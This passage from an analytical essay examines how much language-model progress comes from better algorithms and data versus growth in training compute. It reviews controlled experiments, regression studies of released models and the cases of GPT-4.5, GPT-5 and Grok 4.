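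Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that much of the progress in his earlier estimates may have come from scaling up a few inventions. But he criticises the experiment for extrapolating five orders of magnitude, from runs below 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. The gap is even wider for LSTMs, which were trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match the Retro Transformer at the 2023 budget, more than 100 million times the compute of any LSTM in the experiment.

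Some evidence at intermediate scales supports this. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold from switching to Transformers at compute budgets typical of 2017, and they cite two other estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. But several studies of other design changes found little effect on the scaling exponent, so the Transformer may be unusual.

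Another problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Comparisons of AdamW with other optimizers show how much tuning can matter. Developers of the alternatives have claimed speed-ups of 1.4- to two-fold over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tuned ten optimizers with equal care and found smaller gains. These gains also depended on scale, but they shrank as models grew, with the advantage of one leading group falling from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

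In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) tested his team's results against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model of roughly GPT-2's size as quickly as possible. Entrants use the same data and the same eight chips and must reach the same loss. Compared with methods from 2019, the best entries by 2026 implied an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster, although Gundlach used AI systems to estimate the number of operations from the competition's records.

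That average rate would give a 6.77-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while extrapolating from the original experiments gives only 2.85-fold. Gundlach suspects that some entries use tricks that work only at this size or on this test, but he also thinks his team probably missed some real innovations. So the original accounting is probably incomplete even at small scales, where it doesn't depend on a long extrapolation.

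### Better data or better model design

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares models by their loss on one collection of text, so it cannot measure gains from training on better text. Its current version cites a September 2026 experiment that varied both the model recipe (a design with its training settings) and the training text. The experimenters chose a public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select text that should improve a model's performance.

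They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and used further runs between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP to see how performance changed with compute. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data between 2019 and 2025 increased efficiency 12.0-fold (1.51-fold a year), and the change in model recipe increased it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year).

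In the grid, the effects of data and models on benchmark scores were almost additive. The separate efficiency gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but the experimenters found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The combined gain was also much smaller than the product of the separate gains in the ablations, so credit can be divided between data and models only approximately.

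The experimenters argued that model research still mattered, mainly because it made large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between chips can become too slow. Many improvements in model design removed these obstacles. Experiments at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure the value of those improvements because the obstacles don't arise in such small runs. An improvement that lets a developer use 100 times as much compute may have a compute-equivalent gain of only one in a small run.

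Compute may not be able to replace research, because a larger training run can depend on earlier research on stability and memory. If a developer spent more to train a much larger model, the improvement would look like a return to compute, even though the run would have failed at any budget without that research.

The benefit of better data may also change with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. With little compute, models trained on the unfiltered sample did worst, but once they had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, they beat models trained on any of the filtered versions.

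Larger models could learn something even from very poor text. When the researchers added documents with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it did with the original sample alone. The researchers estimate that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens might become better than one filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Filtering should therefore remain useful for some time, but a 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP may not hold in a frontier run.

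Better data is also hard to separate from better use of data. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach discusses a later reproduction of GPT-2's largest version that matched the original's score on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational text. The original may have used 100 billion. Some of that three- to four-fold saving probably came from not repeating the same text many times. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the quantity fixed, improved efficiency two- to four-fold over the period. The improvement could also be specific to the benchmark, if educational text resembles its questions.

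Evidence from AI companies makes a stronger case for the importance of data than public experiments do. Epoch AI's Ho thinks the researcher Beren Millidge makes this case best. Millidge cites the shift from raw web pages to text that developers process or generate for particular tasks. Data suppliers' revenues also suggest that developers value data. One supplier, Surge AI, took in more than $1 billion. This evidence can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain because the companies haven't published experiments that compare old and new data at the same compute.

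Some apparent progress in data comes from extra compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Studies of efficiency usually count only the compute used to train the small model, not the teacher. If a company spends more on large teachers and then trains better small models from them, an outsider will see a gain in software efficiency, even though much of it came from extra compute.

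### The multipliers that developers claim

AI companies report much faster progress than these experiments show. Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that deliver the same performance for less money. Many cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of two and a few by a factor of ten. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about four each year.

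Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks much of the reported algorithmic progress is double-counting. Four-fold progress a year would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, and Byrnes reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000-fold. But he estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a ten-fold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size and training text. He stresses that he has no experience training language models.

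His main example concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company doubles its chips, and communication between them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold improvement. An analyst who multiplies this by the two-fold growth in chips gets a three-fold gain, but the company is performing only twice as many operations as before. The engineers' work was necessary, but the growth in compute already includes it.

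The same can happen when new chips support less precise arithmetic. If engineers make training work at lower precision and cut its cost 1.3-fold, an analyst might count the saving twice, as better hardware and as better software. Byrnes adds that such optimisations cannot keep multiplying efficiency year after year, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

Byrnes then checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for five, optimisation for 2.5 and better data for eight. Excluding hardware, the gain would be 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Learning algorithms alone would contribute about 1.3-fold a year.

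This shows only that Byrnes's account is possible. The total is a measured cost ratio, but he chose most of the individual factors by judgement, and a larger share for algorithms and a smaller one for data would fit the total equally well. He says he did not check the numbers closely. An experiment on nanochat like the grid of recipes and data could test them.

Readers of Byrnes's post raised two serious objections. The first was that Amodei gave four-fold as the current rate. He had put the rate at about 1.68-fold in 2020 and said it had probably sped up significantly, so multiplying four by itself seven times misrepresents him. The second was that Amodei wrote that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that his newer one includes them. If so, four-fold may be a reasonable estimate of how fast costs are falling, and double-counting occurs only if someone multiplies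 it by growth in compute that already reflects better hardware. Byrnes changed his wording but still doubts that progress has sped up so much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020.

The stronger objection to Byrnes's estimate is that it relies on experiments that tested only a few changes. A commenter listed more than a dozen methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, have published but that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not test. They include finer-grained mixture-of-experts designs, ways to save memory on long texts, and new reinforcement-learning methods. Gundlach replied that most were too recent for a study that ends in 2023. That is a good reason to leave them out, but it also limits what the study can show about progress today. Byrnes partly accepted the objection and raised his estimate to ten-fold, from three- to five-fold.

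Post-training makes the disagreement harder to settle. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a ten-fold increase in pretraining compute would, although these models need much more inference compute. Byrnes treats reinforcement learning as a separate kind of progress because it lets models do new things rather than the same things with less compute. One reader objected that a smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it, which is what efficiency normally means. By that definition, algorithmic progress since 2024 has been much faster than estimated from pretraining experiments. But measuring it would require counting all the compute used for reinforcement learning and longer answers, and companies seldom publish those figures.

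### When compute growth passes for algorithmic progress

The worked example at the start treated compute growth and software progress as separate rates, five-fold and three-fold a year. But when an invention's gain depends on scale, some of the measured software progress can come from compute growth. If *a*/*b* is 0.75, as in the table above, five-fold growth in compute multiplies the gain from one old invention by 1.7 each year. New research would then account for only about 1.75-fold of the three-fold software progress.

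If compute stopped growing, the 1.7-fold part of the gain would stop immediately, and the developer's next 15-fold gain would take 4.8 years instead of the 2.5 in the original example. These numbers are invented, but the exponents measured for LSTMs and Transformers imply a slightly stronger effect. Similarly, a developer that stopped looking for new methods could keep reporting efficiency gains against an old baseline for years, as long as it continued to buy chips.

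Compute doesn't deserve all the credit for the scale-dependent gain, because the same growth in compute would have achieved far less without the Transformer. The Transformer would also have been only a modest improvement if compute had not grown. Since the two effects multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The experiments do show that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to a period in which compute grows more slowly.

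Some progress seems to continue at fixed compute. The speedrun, which held data fixed, showed progress of about 1.6-fold a year, and the grid experiment, which let data improve, showed 1.57-fold. These figures agree partly by coincidence, since the speedrun measures loss on unchanged text and the grid experiment measures benchmark scores that benefit mainly from better text. But both suggest that small models have improved substantially without larger training runs, though more slowly than the usual estimate of three-fold a year. Nobody has published a comparable experiment near frontier scale.

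Forethought argues that more compute also makes good ideas easier to find, because the advantage of a method that works better at scale eventually becomes obvious even when the method is implemented poorly. If so, growth in compute both contributes to real discoveries and inflates the apparent rate of progress. The clearest test of how much methods have improved would be to train models with this year's and last year's methods, using the same data and the same large compute budget. This would cost about as much as two frontier training runs.

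## Statistical studies of released models

Researchers can also estimate software progress from released models by relating each model's benchmark scores to its release date and training compute. Many of these models are far larger than any in the controlled experiments, and most have had post-training. But their developers changed design, data and compute together, so statistics can only partly separate the effects.

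### Two ways to measure software progress

In the simpler design, researchers pick a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum fell from 10^25 FLOP one year to 10^24 the next, software progress was ten-fold. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The compute estimates came mostly from Epoch AI, and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a separate line at each of 12 score levels. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 57-fold.

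The 12 lines give very different rates, from two-fold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Anthropic's model was more efficient than xAI's, but fitting a line counts that difference between companies as a week of progress. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would extrapolate to 240-million-fold a year.

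A reader of Scher's post suspected that such wasteful models accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, so the median is the safer estimate.

In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of target score could also change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. When the target is hard, early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, and new methods seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

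In the other design, researchers fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the three-fold estimate, did this with over 200 measurements of loss from 2012 to 2023. Benchmarks are harder to use over long periods, because old ones become too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

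$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ* turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Two models can be compared without a shared benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

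Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute *F*:

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each consisting of four sizes trained with the same recipe. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

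That result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20, which implies fourfold progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12, which implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but find no strong reason to exclude it.

| Study | Design | Software progress, per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), pretraining | Regression | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
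| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Regression | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best software | Regression | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, cross-check | Fixed score | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher (2025), median | Fixed score | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across score levels |
| Scher, weighted average | Fixed score | 57× | 2× to 30,000× across score levels |
| Scher, overall judgement | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |

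The ranges are not directly comparable. For example, Scher's last range is an 80% interval for the coming year, while Ho and colleagues combine results from different model families. Epoch AI's Ho also lists a 2025 regression by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that found 3-fold progress, with a 95% interval of 2- to 40-fold. Ho's own guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

The higher estimates don't show that progress has sped up since 2023, because they include some of the gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out. Scher also set out to measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Those developers know the capability is possible and can train on the output of the larger models that reached it first. Neither advantage helps a developer trying to go beyond the best existing model, so Scher's rates would be far too high to use in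 place of the three-fold software progress in the worked example at the start.

### What falling prices add

Prices provide a partial check, because a more efficient model should be cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to ten-fold a year, according to passages that Scher quotes. When they restricted the data to open models, to control for competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the decline was about three-fold a year.

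Prices per token have fallen much faster. Scher found a median decline of 37-fold a year and a weighted average of 82-fold. But newer models often generate many more tokens to answer the same question. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. It still cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it used more reasoning tokens. Some of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute at inference.

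Price trends can't show how fast training efficiency is improving, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer, which saves no training compute. Scher treats the price evidence as a small reason to expect slower progress than 20- to 60-fold.

### Why compute and software are hard to separate

Suppose every developer increases its training compute five-fold a year, and benchmark scores rise by ten points a year. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. If ten times the compute adds ten points, growth in compute explains seven of the points and software explains three, as much as doubling compute would add. If ten times the compute adds only five points, growth in compute explains 3.5 points and software explains 6.5, as much as a 20-fold increase in compute would add.

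Researchers can separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods only by using models that depart from the trend of rising compute, such as a small model released this year. This is why Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differ only in size. In most data, the departures are not random, because developers choose how much compute to use and some have better methods than others.

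The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines how this assumption could bias the result. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' gains to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates progress if those developers use less data because they can outperform competitors without it.

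Masking a slowdown would produce the second pattern, because a developer that falls behind on research and makes up for it with a larger training run has weak methods and a lot of compute. If many developers did this, the regression would attribute too little improvement to compute and too much to software, so the published rate of software progress would be too high.

The error from selection could be large. In the 2024 regression, loss fell with the amount of training text at an exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. If selection caused the whole difference, software would be improving at about a ninth of the published exponential rate, so a threefold gain each year would become a gain of 13%. Whitfill calls this estimate a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. The 2024 study attributes its low exponent to the size of the models it covers.

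Whitfill also ran simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates but set the true growth rate at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5 with the amount of data, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, so they show that the bias could be serious but not how large it is.

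Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, called the objection potentially devastating. He still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches give similar estimates and these match what people at AI companies report. The similarity between approaches is weaker evidence than it seems, since they share much of their data and most of their problems. Whitfill recommends running experiments or finding cases where something outside a developer's control changed its compute but not its methods. A delayed chip delivery might be one.

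### Training for the test

A model can also get a better score for its compute because its developer prepared it for that kind of test, for example by adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining text or choosing the text partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, where a model is trained on the test questions themselves.

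"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models (models with no separate fine-tuning) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored seven percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved much more, probably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar examples.

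Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave the practice to copies of the older models, those copies beat the originals by about nine points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the advantage of the newer models. They also took two tests on which newer models had no advantage and rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models then had a large advantage, which memorised test questions would not explain, because the content of the questions had not changed.

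A study that measures the compute needed to reach a fixed score would count all of this as software progress, which is correct in the narrow sense that the developer reaches the score with less compute. But practice for a particular kind of test is an easy, one-time gain that may not carry over to other work. After the adjustment, newer models were only modestly better than older ones relative to their compute.

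The main comparison covers only base models trained with up to about 10^24 FLOP, and heavy training on a narrow task might hide other differences between old and new models. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and on five harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

### Dividing the credit among 809 models

MMLU-Pro is also the main benchmark in the most detailed attempt to divide the credit for progress, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models, because they had no data on how much inference compute those models used. Their regression is

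$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where *y*_i is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and *c*_i its training compute. The term *δ*_t captures progress shared by the whole field in a given period, *ν*_j the advantage of a particular developer, and *ε*_i whatever is left over for the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%.

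Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, so any other effect of size x on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.789). Shared progress between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, raised the log-odds by 0.692. This is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.5 each year.

Developers also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. Within companies, after adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That spread includes the effects of specialisation and fine-tuning, and presumably errors in the compute estimates, so it does not measure differences in methods alone.

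Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the explanatory factors in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, individual model effects explained 47%, and developer effects explained most of the rest. Among major developers, compute explained 45%. Shared progress explained 3% to 10%, depending on the sample.

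The shares measure how much each factor contributes to the differences between models, not how fast methods improve. Shared progress can therefore be fast and still account for a small share. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, so a 7.5-fold improvement explains little of the variation among them.

The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. With only the major developers' models, the published coefficients imply a 2.2-fold gain instead of 7.5-fold. With only their 61 largest models, the gain is about 51-fold, because the estimated return to compute is much lower.

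### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B (which scored 30.2%), with the best in the last, GPT-4.5 (84.6%). Compute's share rose from 77% to 88%. By their figures, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

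The 5,000-fold growth figure is doubtful. Llama 2 70B used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so that growth would mean GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was the largest estimate Epoch had published by September 2025. Mertens and colleagues took the model sizes and amounts of training text for large proprietary models from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes its own estimates, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. A commenter on Scher's post put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP but gave no source.

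A lower figure for GPT-4.5's training compute would shift credit from compute to the individual model. The table changes only that figure and keeps the published return to compute. A new regression might give a somewhat higher return, which would restore part of compute's share.

| | Published: 4 × 10^27 FLOP | If 5 × 10^26 FLOP | If 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute since Llama 2 70B | 5,000× | 600× | 240× |
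| Log-odds gained from compute | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| From shared progress | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| From the developer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Compute's part of the total gain of 2.5 | 115% | 86% | 74% |
| Compute's share of GPT-4.5's performance | 88% | about 80% | about 76% |

In the published version, compute explains more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 appears to be very inefficient. The last row is approximate because a share of performance depends on the level of compute chosen as the starting point. The published shares of 77% and 88% are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP. With that starting point, compute still dominates at the lower figures, but the claim that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute loses most of its support.

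Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates for proprietary models and found that compute was still the largest factor. However, their compute figure for the best remaining model, DeepSeek V3, may be too high. They use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates only 3.8 × 10^24 for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Mertens and colleagues may have counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would explain less than a third of the improvement over Llama 2 70B, and DeepSeek would look much more efficient than the 2.3-fold estimate suggests. The components listed for this comparison also don't add up to the printed total.

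Below the frontier, progress comes mainly from better methods. In January 2023, the smallest major-developer model to score at least 15% needed about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that threshold with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

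These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Frontier developers combine better methods with much larger training runs, so most of the gain in score comes from compute. When a model reaches the same score with less compute, only better methods can explain the result. Some of the small models may also have benefited from distillation.

The compute term in the frontier result includes the benefit of the engineering that makes large runs possible, so the result doesn't show that a developer could stop doing research and rely on compute. Mertens and colleagues also found that frontier progress depended less on compute when they added the reasoning models they had excluded, though compute remained the largest factor.

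Ho and colleagues, whose data include reasoning models, attribute a much bigger share of progress to software. They estimate that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, and that better software would add about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed fixed. That is roughly half the total, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units means the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

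Mertens and colleagues' results contain one possible sign that scaling hid weak progress on efficiency. The effect of shared progress was 0.702 in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and 0.692 in the last period. Frontier scores kept rising while the field's shared methods apparently stopped improving. But the standard errors are well over 0.1, so the regression could easily have missed further progress. The study also excludes reasoning models, and so leaves out what was probably the most important new method of late 2024.

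### Do older models predict newer ones?

If software were improving quickly, models released later should beat predictions based on the compute and scores of earlier ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using thousands of post-trained models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the scores at each level of pretraining compute. The curve estimates the score a developer can achieve with good post-training, and a few exceptional models have little effect on it. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of difficult maths problems.

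They fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models beat the curve on maths and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, especially in the earliest comparison. The maths curve kept rising over time.

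This test is poor at detecting slow change, because the later periods last only three months each. If software progress were three-fold a year, three months of it would be equivalent to using 1.3 times the compute. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the return to compute, that would raise a score of 50% by about two percentage points. A curve can pass the test each time and still drift upwards over a year.

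The two studies nonetheless have similar findings on maths, though they are not independent, since both draw mainly on the same public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the curve on knowledge-heavy tests but well below it on maths, so post-training has much more room to help in maths. Mertens and colleagues also found more shared progress in maths, 11-fold compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. An index that averages many benchmarks could keep rising because of maths while methods for other tasks barely improve.

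## What the record of frontier models shows

Two OpenAI models from 2025 come closest to a natural experiment on scaling, in which a developer changes training compute sharply and outsiders can see what happens to performance. GPT-4.5 used far more compute than GPT-4 and disappointed many people. GPT-5 did much better, though it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI also changed its methods and data, so neither case isolates the effect of compute. Outsiders don't have reliable compute figures for the leading models of 2026.

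The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The margin of error is two or three points for most of the recent models and wider for older ones.

### GPT-4.5 and the price of a larger model

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the Substack writer tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI didn't have enough chips in one place for the run. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team had to spread it over several clusters, which required changing its software. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times the prices Lockwood lists for GPT-4o.

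GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in Epoch AI's data, 11.4 points above GPT-4 and the highest of any model without reasoning training. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model from the previous October, which would have been "a big disaster".

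A disappointing product can still follow the scaling trend. To estimate how much ten times the compute should have improved performance, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, and tmychow assumed that its methods had hardly improved in that time. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

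A rough check with the ECI gives a less certain answer. Between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models in the index, compute rose about 50-fold and the score rose 13.6 points, or 8 points for each ten-fold increase. The Llama 2 family gained 15 points from a ten-fold increase. At the Llama 3.1 rate, compute explains 8 points of GPT-4.5's 11.4-point gain, which leaves about three for two years of better methods. At the Llama 2 rate, compute alone should have added more points than GPT-4.5 gained. The Llama 3.1 rate is probably the better guide to large models, because going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters in that family added only 3.5 points.

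GPT-4.5 is good evidence that more pretraining had become poor value, since reasoning training offered larger gains for less money. It is only weak evidence that returns to pretraining had broken down.

### GPT-5, Grok 4 and the cheaper route

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to typically spend about 100 times as much on pretraining compute as on post-training compute. Around September 2024, new reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

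Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining about ten-fold without losing performance. For example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million and get the same performance. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow because the model has to generate its own practice answers. Developers also need many trial runs and a lot of good practice tasks before they commit to a long run. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

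GPT-5 therefore shows that better methods can replace a lot of compute in the final training run. But Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, which moves some of the compute to inference.

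xAI went the other way with Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI listed in 2025. It scored 146.9 in July, about the same as OpenAI's o3 had in April and three points below GPT-5 a month later. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. If he is right, Grok 4 is the clearest public case of a developer making up for weaker methods with compute. It brought xAI level with the leaders, at several times GPT-5's training compute. Nobody outside xAI can confirm that its methods were weaker, though, and three points is close to the margin of error.

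According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. But o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4, and at the two Llama rates, tripling the compute would explain only four to seven of those points. Training runs grew too little to have hidden a lack of progress in methods. Part of the remaining gain still came from compute, because o3 uses far more of it for each answer.

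### Training or longer answers?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made the first public attempt to quantify the gain from reasoning training, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training, then used it to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x. Across three benchmarks and two model families, the estimates ranged from 1x (no gain) to 100x, with 10x in the middle.

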